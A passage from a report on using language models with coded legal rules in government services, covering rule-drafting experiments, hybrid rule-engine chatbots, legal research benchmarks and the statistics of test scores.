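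Waddington (2025), in *Issues with the use and coding of "may" in Commonwealth legislation*, draws on work in Jersey's drafting office to argue that programmers can encode discretionary provisions, under which an official "may" do something. If the Heating Grant Act allowed the agency to waive the income limit for hardship, the code could record who holds that power and when it arises, then wait for an official to enter a decision. A program that left the provision out would refuse every household above the limit without anyone considering a waiver.

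Drafters can also write laws to be easier to encode. Digital.govt.nz advises them to separate factual conditions, such as age, from legal ones, such as reasonableness, and to put uncertain conditions last so that they don't cast doubt on the rest. Used with restraint, this approach also makes laws clearer to human readers. But drafters risk replacing a flexible standard with a rigid number because the number is easier to code. A contributor to *LSPR's Blog Symposium on "Rules as Code"* (Law School Policy Review, 2025) addresses the worry that the needs of coding will dictate the law, and replies that automated systems can produce valuable information about legislation that has become too long and complex for people to know.

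Even a law that is well suited to coding can be coded incorrectly. The three kinds of debt in the bankruptcy experiment had the fixed structure that advocates look for, yet thirteen of fifteen teams coded them incorrectly. Accuracy requires repeated checking by people who understand both the law and the program, and few people do. A proficient coder reportedly encodes four or five pages of legal text a day, and many burn out. At that rate, one person would need about three years to encode 3,000 pages of benefits law, not counting checks or amendments.

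## Can language models write and apply coded rules?

Coding a government's benefits law at four or five pages a day takes years of skilled work. A language model can draft code for the same pages in minutes. It can also turn a situation described in everyday words into the facts a rule engine needs, a task the legal expert systems left to their users. A hybrid system relies on a model for this task in every case, and may also rely on one to draft its rules.

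In the tests so far, models have written useful drafts of coded rules, but the drafts often gave wrong results, and the mistakes were hard to see without running the code on known cases. Results were more dependable when people wrote correct rules, but the engine still gives a wrong answer if the model records a fact wrongly.

### Drafting rules for Dutch permits

A Dutch resident who wants to put up a wind turbine can check the legal requirements on the Omgevingsloket, a government website. The answers come from decision models, which are linked tables of "when X, then Y" rules that specialists wrote by hand from the Environment and Planning Act. Under one of these models, the owner must notify the authorities before building if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two metres across, is not part of a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea.

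Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write 95 of these decision models afresh. Fifty determine what an activity requires (nothing, general rules, a notification or a permit), and 45 check whether a notification or permit application meets the submission requirements. The language model worked from four kinds of input:

- the legal text alone
- the text with labels marking who does what to whom
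- the text with a list of the questions the decision model must ask and the results it can return
- the text with both the labels and the list

Graus ran each combination five times, which produced 95 × 4 × 5 = 1,900 drafts.

The list of questions and results helped most, making the drafts 37% to 54% more similar in structure to the official versions. The labels added nothing measurable once the model had the list. But writing the list takes a good deal of legal work, since somebody has to read the act and notice, for example, that a turbine in the North Sea is a special case. Graus argues that legal experts would do this anyway, and proposes that they specify the questions and results, let the model draft the logic, and then check it.

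Graus ran the drafts written with the list and compared their results with those of the official versions. This was practical for 58 of the 95 decision models, for a total of 13,080 combinations of answers. The drafts matched the official result on 51% of combinations on average, or 53% when the language model also had the labels. Agreement was about 60% for the submission checks and 40% to 43% for the decisions about what an activity requires.

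The figure for submission checks is less impressive than it sounds, because the checks return only yes or no and random guesses would agree half the time. The lower figure is partly an artefact, because 17 of the 24 official models behind it contain a placeholder that is always false and return a constant result instead of applying a real test. Without those 17, agreement rises to 57%. The test also gives combinations that almost never occur the same weight as common ones.

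The same prompt could produce a good or a bad draft, depending on which example it included in that run. When only the best of five runs was counted, 19 of the 58 drafts matched the official version completely and 29 matched it on at least 90% of combinations. An agency coding a new law would have no official version to compare with, so it would need a good set of test cases to pick out the best draft.

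Reading the drafts would not be enough to check them, because a reviewer who compared the diagrams might have approved a wrong draft and rejected a correct one. A draft of the rules on wind turbine noise scored 0.85 for structural similarity to the official version, where 1 is identical, but gave the same result for only 30% of combinations. A draft for alarm systems scored 0.37 but gave the same result for every combination. It used two decision tables where the specialists had used nine, because about half the steps in the official models only pass a value along.

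These results probably understate what current models can do. Graus switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, gave it one example and did not let it test its code. OpenAI has also released stronger models since then. However, the study measures agreement with the official decision models, which people wrote, and people also make mistakes and disagree when they encode rules.

### From benefit manuals to code

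Researchers at Georgetown University tried a similar task with two American programmes: SNAP, which helps people buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports four experiments with rules from seven states. The team used GPT-4o and the 2024 versions of the ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots.

| Task | Material supplied | Result |
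|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about eligibility | None | About 4.2 out of 5 for current, state-specific information, but 2.9 for completeness |
| Summarise the eligibility rules | Passages from state manuals | State averages of 4.2 to 5.0 for accuracy, but 1.7 to 3.2 for completeness |
| Fill in a template of rules | None, or passages from state manuals | No income or asset limits correct without the manuals, nearly all values correct with them |
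| Write a program for one rule | An excerpt from Georgia's manual | Partly correct at best |

The summaries' main weakness was missing conditions, but some were also wrong. When the researchers asked who is eligible for SNAP in Georgia, the system listed being 53 to 59 years old, living with someone under 18 and already receiving SNAP. A program based on that summary would have refused almost everyone. The system had apparently presented a passage about a narrow group of recipients as the general rule.

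The template worked much better. People had drawn up a list of slots, such as the income limit for each household size, and the model only had to find the values. Given passages from the manuals, it filled nearly all the slots correctly for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. One exception was Georgia's certification period, which is how long an award lasts. The relevant passage was missing from the collection, and the model entered a wrong value instead of leaving the slot empty.

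In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. The researchers had checked that the excerpt GPT-4o was given contained everything the program needed. With a short prompt, the program used the applicant's school status without collecting it, and crashed. A detailed eight-step prompt produced the best program, but it was only partly correct.

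Errors accumulated when the model worked in stages, although the researchers had expected this approach to improve results. The model first summarised the policy, stating that people aged 51 to 59 must register but leaving out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. It then outlined a program that exempted every carer, although the policy exempts only those who look after a young child or an incapacitated person. The final program did not run.

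The crashes matter less today, because a current model can run its program and use the error message to repair the code. But a missing exemption produces no error message, so the program runs and wrongly tells a sick 55-year-old to register for work. Finding such a mistake requires test cases with known answers, and Digital Government Hub lists the lack of cases written by policy experts as a limitation of its evaluation.

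*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) reports much higher scores. Its system turns the data breach laws of 13 US states into Python code that passes 89% of its tests. But each test checks one attribute of a provision, such as whether it imposes an obligation or gives a permission. None checks whether a particular company must notify its customers. The researchers also designed the structure of the code by hand, so the model had to sort the legal text into categories they had already chosen.

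### Code that a model checks

If people are slow to check code, a language model could do it. In *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 translates each provision of a law into code that states when the provision applies, what counts as complying with it, and any effect it has on other provisions. A language-model verifier scores the code on five criteria, such as whether it reflects the exceptions, and sends it back with comments for up to ten rounds. For each case, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answers a checklist of questions, and the code combines the answers.

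The checklist has separate questions about who acted, what they did, when and where. In one Korean case, a public agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and disclosed this on its website in October 2021. A model that judged the case directly found the disclosure sufficient. One checklist question was whether the agency had disclosed the arrangement in June 2020, and the program found a violation.

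Kim and colleagues measured how well the system identified the provisions that each party had broken. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of reported violations that are real) with recall R (the share of real violations that the system reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Law | Small model alone | Best rival method | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
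| EU data protection regulation | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Korean privacy law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

The code clearly helped the small model with all three laws. Its lead over the best rival method was largest for the Korean law, which has the most cross-references per article. But with a recall of 80%, the Korean F1 score implies a precision of about 42%, so more than half of the violations the system reported were not violations according to the Korean regulator's decisions. An agency could use such a system to select files for review, but should not issue penalties based on its findings alone.

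Having a model check the code was necessary but did not guarantee that the code was correct. Without the verifier, the code was invalid for all three laws. Yet when the researchers allowed 14 rounds instead of ten, the Korean score fell by 16 points. The researchers acknowledge that the checks confirm a well-formed decision procedure but not that the code keeps the meaning of the statute. If the model that writes the code and the model that checks it misread an exception in the same way, the code will pass.

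### Tax questions with a logic solver

SARA, a collection that Holzenberger and colleagues published in 2020, allows a cleaner comparison of generated and hand-written rules in tax law. It contains nine sections of the US tax code, which they edited to remove ambiguities, and 376 invented cases. The answer is yes or no in 276 cases and an amount of tax in the other 100. People translated every section and case into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. A Prolog engine solves all the cases with these translations, so any mistake by a hybrid system comes from the model's translation.

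*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested several models on the 100 tax calculations. Each model either worked out the tax directly or wrote the rules and facts as a Prolog program for an engine to run. If the program failed or took longer than ten seconds, the system abstained. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. The paper also tested accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agreed.

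| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | 24% |
| GPT-5, generated rules | 53 | 13 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5, direct, two attempts agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | 11% |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | 44% |
| o3, generated rules | 75 | 15 | 10 | 17% |
| o3, generated rules, two attempts agree | 65 | 9 | 26 | 12% |
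| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, generated rules | 39 | 31 | 30 | 44% |

With the engine, o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 also gave fewer wrong answers, but mostly because it answered less often. It avoided 11 wrong answers but lost 23 correct ones, and the answers it did give were only slightly more reliable. Whether a program crashes is a poor test of whether its answer is reliable, because a program with the wrong tax rate still runs. GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones when it was asked twice without an engine than when it generated rules.

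Counting mistakes does not show how much they cost, so Jurayj and colleagues also estimated the average loss per tax return:

- Tax overpaid: the amount overpaid
- Tax underpaid by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the tax due: 20% of the shortfall
- Abstention: $270, the average cost to an American of filing a return
- Any other result: nothing

If a household owes $30,000 in tax and the system calculates $33,000, the household loses $3,000. If the system calculates $22,000, the household is $8,000 short and the penalty is $1,600. A result of $26,000 counts as zero cost because it brings no penalty, although the tax office could still demand the missing $4,000. By this measure, o3 with generated rules had the lowest cost of any combination in the table, at $47 per return, compared with $6,432 when o3 calculated the tax directly. GPT-5 with two agreeing attempts cost $219 per return,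 but a few large errors can move that figure by more than $200 either way.

The researchers then gave the models the hand-written rules and five similar cases with their translations, so the models only had to translate the facts. They report that this could improve performance "dramatically". *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces counts for this setting in which GPT-5 is wrong on 2 cases instead of 13 and o3 on 7 instead of 15. The number of correct answers also falls slightly, to 50 for GPT-5 and 68 for o3. These counts need some caution because they put o3 well ahead of GPT-4.1, whereas Jurayj and colleagues write that chat models consistently beat reasoning models once they had the hand-written rules.

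Even with perfect rules, translating the facts into the terms the rules use is difficult. The SARA rules recognise 61 kinds of event and property, each with its own format. If a rule requires a payment with a payer and a date, but the model records a salary with an employer and a year, the engine may not find the income, even though the record is accurate.

SARA has been public since 2020, so its cases and answers may be in models' training data. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3 made clear errors on SARA and did especially badly on invented statutes. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore changed amounts in the rules, changed amounts in the cases by up to 30%, and recomputed the answers. They conclude that memorisation had inflated the scores of models working alone, and that hybrid systems handled the changes better. This matters for tax and benefits because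 the thresholds change every year and a model may have memorised the old ones.

However, the hybrid systems in that comparison ran the same hand-written rules that produced the reference answers, so their rules were correct by definition. An agency's encoding could contain errors. The comparison shows how much a correct encoding helps, but it doesn't show how to produce one.

Other SARA results are harder to compare. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), by Sadowski and Chudziak, describes a system in which several models build the logic and a solver does the calculation. The system scored between 78% and 88%, but an answer counted as correct if it came within 10% of the right tax. On the yes-or-no cases, Kim and colleagues' generated code reached 83%, compared with 79% for GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 Mini, a cheaper model, reached 81% alone, and a lead of one or two points is within the variation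 between runs.

### How the Danish chatbot records facts

In a government service, the facts come from citizens, whose descriptions are not worded like tax exercises. Chalkidis and colleagues built a working prototype of a hybrid chatbot around an 11-page Danish guideline from the Covid-19 pandemic on what to do after contact with an infected person. Many readers were unsure how to interpret the guideline and called a helpline, where some waited for hours.

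People wrote the coded version of the guideline as a graph of events, each of which is a question to answer or a step to take. The rule engine tracks which events are possible, which are required and which no longer apply. It selects the next question, and the citizen clicks an option or types a reply. The language model turns a typed reply into a value for that question and sometimes infers answers to other open questions. A program then checks that the value has the right form, for example that the answer to a question asking for a date is a date. The engine records the value, works out which questions remain and returns its conclusion when none are left.

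In the published example, the chatbot asks whether the user lives with the infected person. The user replies "No way, it is my neighbor", and the model records "No". A web form could collect the same fact, but the chatbot lets people answer in their own words. The engine ensures that the conversation covers every required question and reaches only conclusions that the rules allow.

Chalkidis and colleagues did not measure how often the chatbot's answers are right, so "accurate" in the paper's title describes an aim. Because privacy rules prevent them from using real conversations, they plan to build a large set of invented cases, have case workers review them, and score both the legal outcome and how faithfully the model reads what users write. Their second application, grants for students with disabilities, is still in development. Scaling up will take work, because the graphs become hard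 to follow beyond 20 to 30 events, and the project's tools for turning legal text into graphs cannot yet handle rules that depend on data.

### When a fact is a legal judgment

The Covid-19 guideline also asks whether the user had physical contact with the infected person. Suppose, to simplify, that anyone who did counts as a close contact and must take a test. Anders writes: "On Saturday I helped my neighbour carry a sofa up three floors. We were face to face the whole way, but we never touched."

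| Model's entry for "physical contact" | Engine's conclusion |
|---|---|
| No | Anders is not a close contact and needs no test |
| Yes | Anders is a close contact and must take a test |

The engine derives both conclusions correctly, but they cannot both be right for Anders. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine "cannot reject a value that is correctly typed yet incorrectly inferred".

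The facts of what happened on the stairs are undisputed, but the meaning of "physical contact" in this guideline is not settled. Read literally, the term requires touching, but because the guideline was meant to stop an airborne infection, it might also include ten minutes of heavy breathing at arm's length. Choosing between these readings is legal interpretation, as is deciding whether a toy car is a vehicle. The older expert systems referred such questions to the user or an official. In a hybrid system, the model can choose a reading while filling in a field, and the record will show only "physical contact: no".

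Other entries don't need this kind of judgment. For example, turning "Saturday" into a date only requires reading the document, and a program can check the result against a calendar. Some hybrid designs also require the model to support each fact with a word-for-word quotation from the document. That would catch an invented meeting but not a doubtful classification, since the quotation supporting it, "we never touched", does appear in Anders's message.

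Boven, Behnke and Graus tested how well models make such judgments in Dutch insolvency law in *Machina Pauliana* (2026). When a company goes bankrupt, the insolvency practitioner can undo earlier transactions that harmed its creditors. For example, a director might have sold himself the company car and deducted the price from a loan he claimed to have made to the company. The practitioner must show that the transaction was voluntary, that it harmed the creditors, and that the debtor knew or should have known this. If the company received something in return, the other party must have known too. For certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge.

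The researchers coded these rules by hand with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models supplied the inputs, and for the three open-textured terms they could consult passages from 846 judgments. The system reached the right verdict in six or seven of ten cases that courts had decided, depending on the model. Supplying more judgments changed the reasoning the models gave but hardly changed the number of correct verdicts.

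Ten cases are too few for a reliable accuracy rate, and most came from a law journal that publishes difficult ones. Boven and colleagues also report no results for the same models without the rule engine, so it is unclear how much the engine helped. The models did fairly well on whether a transaction was voluntary and whether it harmed creditors, but very badly on the knowledge requirement, where only 7% to 16% of their "yes" entries matched the reference answers. In one case, two models cited the same precedent but reached opposite conclusions about harm to creditors.

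In another case, the engine corrected a mistake about dates but could not correct a legal misjudgment. The court treated the debtor's knowledge as established because the parties had not sufficiently disputed it. All three models recorded it as unproven, and from that input the engine validly concluded that the transaction stood. One model also wrote that a transaction from 2005 fell within a year of a bankruptcy in 2009. The engine compared the dates and correctly did not apply the presumption, but the model's written explanation still contained the mistake.

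### Can a hybrid answer be a hallucination?

Chalkidis and colleagues argue that a hybrid system's output is not a hallucination because it describes a valid logical proof, but this is true of only one of the steps that lead to an answer.

| Step | Possible error | What the engine guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the rule | The code omits an exemption | Nothing |
| Recording the facts | The model misreads or misclassifies what the citizen wrote | Nothing about the content, though a separate check can confirm its form |
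| Deriving the result | None, if the software works | The result follows from the coded rules and recorded facts |
| Wording the result | The explanation differs from the derivation | Nothing, if a model writes the text freely |

The Danish prototype largely avoids the last risk, because the conversation ends with the engine's conclusion. But if a hallucination is any false statement of law or fact, the prototype can still produce one. If "physical contact" in the guideline was meant to include meetings like the one on the stairs, the prototype misstates Anders's obligations when it tells him that he needs no test. The proof behind the answer may make him and the officials less likely to question it.

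The rules may also allow several answers. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to check which provisions of Chinese criminal law apply to a case. In its example, a man with earlier drug convictions sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets. The solver found that the sentence could be up to three years. The system proposed two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The court had imposed one year and two months and a fine of 11,000 yuan. Both prison terms satisfy the coded rule, so the solver could not determine which was appropriate.

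Small error rates add up here, as they do in a retrieval system. If a model records each fact correctly 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get every fact right in only 78% of cases with eight facts. Some wrong facts will not change the result, but when one does, the engine will give the wrong answer with the same complete chain of reasons as a right one.

### Checking facts before the engine uses them

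The simplest remedy is to ask the user. When the Danish chatbot infers an answer to a question it has not yet asked, the user must confirm the value before the engine receives it. When the user answers a question directly, the chatbot shows how it interpreted the reply and lets the user correct it, but the value goes to the engine without confirmation, so an inattentive user could miss a wrong entry. An agency could require users to confirm every fact that affects the result, though this would make the conversation longer.

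Asking users to confirm what the model recorded works well for catching misreadings, such as a record that the neighbour lives with the user, but it works poorly for legal terms. Anders would confirm "no physical contact" because he never touched his neighbour and does not know how the authorities use the phrase. The chatbot would have to show him a definition with examples, or ask how close he stood and for how long. The coded rule could then apply a limit that officials had chosen in advance. This would return the interpretation to officials who are accountable for it and treat everyone alike, though a fixed limit will sometimes give a harsh or silly result.

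With a rule engine, the system can also easily check whether a doubtful fact matters by running the rules once with "yes" and once with "no". If Anders lived with his neighbour and that alone made him a close contact, both runs would give the same result, and nobody would need to decide what counts as physical contact. If the results differ, the system can ask another question or pass the case to an official. Three doubtful facts require eight runs, which take a computer a fraction of a second.

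The system must first recognise that a fact is doubtful, but the language service in the Danish prototype does not report a confidence level. Chen and colleagues have one model read each case as a prosecutor and another as defence counsel. An agency could similarly have one model argue for the claimant and another against, and treat any fact on which they differ as unsettled. Kim and colleagues let the model answer "not in the record" as well as yes or no, which gives a reviewer a list of missing information. But their system cannot distinguish information that is missing from the record from information the model overlooked.

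The agency should store the citizen's own words next to each recorded value so that officials can review it later. An official who sees "physical contact: no" beside the story of the sofa can question the classification, which wouldn't be visible from the entry alone.

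## What does separation add when the model is strong?

Many of the tests above used models that developers have since replaced. The strongest models of late 2026 state a good deal of law correctly from internal knowledge, so an agency could reasonably ask whether it still needs to maintain a corpus or an encoding.

Access to legal texts helps the best models little on one recent test and a great deal on another. How much it helps depends largely on how complete and well sourced an answer has to be. People also need an external source to check an answer, reproduce it later or correct it, however accurate the model is.

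### Legal databases against the open web

The most direct comparison is *VLAIR* (October 2025) by Vals AI, the testing company mentioned earlier. Law firms contributed 200 questions about US law with reference answers, and Vals AI later dropped one question because it contained an error. In July 2025 the company put the questions to ChatGPT, which could search the open web, and to three legal products with their own databases: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

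The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored 6 points higher on average for the quality of their sources. On accuracy, sources and presentation combined, the four AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%. These scores are percentages of the available points. An answer with the right conclusion and some minor mistakes earned two of the three points for accuracy, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that four in five answers were free of errors.

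Two questions show what each kind of source contributes. One was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. Colorado had such a rule, but its repeal took effect on 1 July 2025. ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose rules remained, though it cited only an article. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado. The other was about the new limits on campaign contributions. The legal products found them, while ChatGPT told the user to check the election commission's website.

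The largest publishers are missing from the results, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, which may make the remaining legal products look better than the market as a whole. It also has a customer relationship with at least one participant. The test therefore shows that three smaller legal products were about as accurate as ChatGPT in mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about Westlaw or Lexis.

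### How much law the models already know

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models, including newer ones, on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. The models answered first from internal knowledge, then with a tool that searched the statutes in force on the date of the decision, and finally with the sections that the court had relied on. Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the rubric of the Thai bar exam, under which an answer with the wrong verdict can earn at most 4.

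| Model | Internal knowledge | With statute search | With the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

Even a perfect search would have improved Claude Fable 5.1's score by only 0.64 points. Working from internal knowledge, the model cited 6,157 sections and invented none, while one weak model invented 53% of the sections it cited. The search tool added 2.6 points to the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download.

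Qwen3-8B scored lower with the tool because the model never used it. Three other small models never used it either. One of these, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, stopped searching after its developers trained it on Thai legal text. The model it was built from had searched about three times per question. If an agency gives a model a statute database and lets it decide when to search, the model could therefore answer from internal knowledge alone. GOV.UK Chat avoids this by running the search for every ordinary question.

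The result was very different on American questions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also from Vals AI, tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions written by practising attorneys. An answer passed only if it contained every element the attorneys considered necessary and its cited sources passed a check. With tools for searching the web and court decisions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, compared with 8.7% without them.

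The strict pass mark explains part of that drop. The questions had about nine required elements on average. If a model gets each of nine elements right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all nine right only 39% of the time. A model without tools must also recall its sources from training, and one invalid web address fails the whole answer. But with partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% with tools and 63.0% without, a much larger gap than the best models showed in Thailand.

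The two tests also used different models and different kinds of question. The American attorneys wrote their questions around new facts so that models could not have memorised the answers. The Thai questions come from public court decisions, some decades old, which the models may have seen in training. That could have raised their scores when they were given no documents, so the American test is probably the better guide to how models handle an unfamiliar case. The American test cannot show whether a curated database works better than the open web, because every model with tools had access to both.

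Question format matters too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models correctly answered 90.5% of 305 multiple-choice questions, but citizens do not supply four options with their questions. *LexRubric* (2026) reports that on Chinese law, most strong models score higher on exam questions than on legal consultations, in which users give longer and more varied accounts of their situation.

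### The case for relying on a strong model with search

Those who think separation is becoming unnecessary can point to the similar accuracy scores in the Vals AI comparison and the best models' small gains in the Thai test. A curated collection also fails on whatever its curators left out, as Canada's scripted chatbot Charlie did with business taxes. Coded rules cover even less. A rule engine with only the Heating Grant Act cannot determine how a heating grant affects housing benefit, which a person asking about the grant may also need to know.

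Specialised legal models offer no clear advantage either. *LexRubric* found that general models did better than most models built for law, though many of the legal models were older. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters trained with an emphasis on legal and tax work. The company had good reason to look for a lead over general models, but by its own measurements, its model averaged 78.4% on legal tests, compared with 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

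This case is strongest for models that search and much weaker for models that rely on internal knowledge. Any search keeps the text of the law outside the model, so a model that searches official websites is still using text separation, but with a larger and less controlled corpus. The dispute over whether to use the web or a curated database is about who selects the documents.

Waiting for models to learn more law also looks like a poor plan. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored slightly lower than the previous version when answering from internal knowledge, 3.79 against 3.92, but 0.68 points higher with the search tool. It had become better at using legal texts without knowing more law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared nine models given further training on Thai or legal text with related models that lacked it. Only three gained about half a point when answering from internal knowledge,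 and all three remained below 2 out of 10.

Cost is another reason to use an external source. With search, a question in the Thai test cost $1.74 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.024 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An agency that chooses the cheaper model, or one small enough to run on its own computers, depends heavily on the documents. In *GRACE* (2026), a small model trained to answer questions about Canadian statutes made unsupported citations 19.5% of the time when it had the statute and 83.2% of the time when it did not.

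### When the answer depends on old law

A strong model with good search can still read the wrong version of a statute. In one of the Thai cases, an insured woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the relevant section did not list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added them in 2015. A model awarded the money to the sister when given the current text, but agreed with the court when given the old text.

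Such cases are common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai decisions and found that about half cite law that has since changed. They then gave 13 open-weight models the right sections in both the old and current versions. When a section had been amended, the models scored 0.25 points lower on average with the current text than with the old one. They scored 0.45 points lower when the amendment had changed the rule, and no lower when it had changed only the wording. When parliament had repealed the section, leaving no current text to read, they scored 0.79 points lower.

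Of the 13 models, the better ones lost more points. Muse Glimmer, the best of them, lost 0.45 points on amended sections and 1.35 on repealed ones. The researchers attribute this to strong models building their answers on the text they receive. If they are right, supplying the correct version becomes more important as models get better at reading. The experiment did not include the strongest commercial models, which may remember enough of the old law to notice the problem.

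A test that checks only section numbers would miss nearly all of this. Where amendments had changed the rule, the score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the models cited the right section in the wrong version. Agencies also risk using the wrong version whenever someone appeals against last year's decision. A curated database with dated versions can be filtered by date, as described earlier, but open web search usually cannot.

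### Audit, repeatability and correction

The companies that sell rule engines no longer claim that models are bad at law. In *Same Facts, Different Answer*, a sponsored article for the vendor Neota Logic, Aziz (2026) calls the models excellent and asks instead whether an organisation can reproduce a decision made in January under January's rules. If the rules are in a prompt, the organisation can keep the old prompt, but the supplier may have changed the model since.

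That is a problem for an agency defending an old decision in court. The agency can reduce it by keeping fixed copies of an open-weight model, the prompt and the corpus. But a fixed model may still treat two people in the same situation differently because they describe it in different words. A rule engine guarantees both people the same result only if the language model has recorded the same facts for each.

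Aziz also writes that one application on the company's platform has about 109 million possible paths through its rules, and that every one is open to inspection. This is useful because an official can look up the path that produced a disputed decision. Nobody could inspect all the paths, which would take about three and a half years at one path per second.

Gorissen, in *Why have a rules-as-code programming language now that AI solved coding?*, similarly argues that writing rules as code is now easy and checking them is the slow part. If a model translates a tax rule into Python, a general-purpose programming language, only programmers can check the result. In L4, a language designed for legal rules, a clause states who must, may or must not do something, by when, and what follows if they comply or fail to. Its terms can match the wording of the act, so the official responsible for the rule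 could read the code. A program also rejects badly formed rules. Gorissen's company, Legalese, makes L4, and the essay contains no test of whether officials find more mistakes in L4 than in Python.

The readability argument is plausible, but Gorissen goes too far in writing that the language "does not let it lie". A rule can be well formed and still have the wrong income limit, and the Dutch permit experiment showed how easily a reader can approve a faulty draft.

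The next table separates what a builder can guarantee through the design of a system from what only a test can estimate.

| Property | Model alone | Text separation | Hybrid with a rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited document exists | No guarantee | Guaranteed if a program checks each citation against the corpus | Guaranteed if each rule is linked to a stored source |
| A quotation is word for word | No guarantee | Guaranteed if a program compares it with the passage | Guaranteed with the same check |
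| The same inputs give the same result | Only with a fixed model and suitable settings | Only if the corpus and search are fixed as well | Guaranteed for the same rules and recorded facts |
| The system records how it derived the result | No guarantee | It can record the passages supplied, but not how the model used them | Guaranteed for the rules and facts the engine used |
| The system found all the relevant law | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |
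| The answer or the code gives the law its right meaning | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |
| The facts are right and complete | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |

A better model can improve the last three rows without changing the first four. For example, a program needs a list of real decisions to check that a cited decision exists, and that list is an external source even if the model never reads it. An agency with an excellent model might therefore use its collection less to supply answers and more to check them.

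### What a test score can establish

Suppose an agency draws 300 questions at random from those that citizens ask, and experts find no errors in the answers. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 answers without an error would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a system answers about 300 questions without a mistake, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so the agency would need about 3,000 answers without a mistake to support a claim of at most one error in 1,000.

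For a score below 100%, the usual margin at 95% confidence depends on the score s and the number of answers n. With a score of 90% on 1,338 answers, the number that the GOV.UK Chat team reviewed in its app pilot, the margin is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,338) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough for most purposes, but it does not make the remaining errors rare. Out of 15,000 answers, about 1,500 would miss the standard, and the margin puts the number between roughly 1,260 and 1,740.

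Both calculations assume a random sample of real questions and correct grading. Their results are also averages across all questions. If 1% of questions come from foster carers, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Three correct answers out of three are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% for that group. An agency should therefore test extra questions about exceptions, recent amendments and transitional rules, and report each group's results separately. It can then estimate overall accuracy by weighting each group's results by how often people ask such questions.

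A small lead often doesn't show that one system is better than another. In the American research test, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude failed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the public ranking based on the same test, had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 55.77% on 5 November 2026. The scores are consistent with a set of 208 questions, in which case the top five models would be within two questions of each other. Each score has a margin of error of almost seven points.

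The agency also has to keep some questions secret. If it publishes them all, developers may train on them, and the score will stop predicting how the system handles new questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues published 498 questions for others to use, kept the 500 used for their ranking private, and held back another 672 in case the private set leaks. An agency could also rerun the same private questions after every update to check whether the new version of the model gets any wrong that the old one got right.

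### When a language model does the grading

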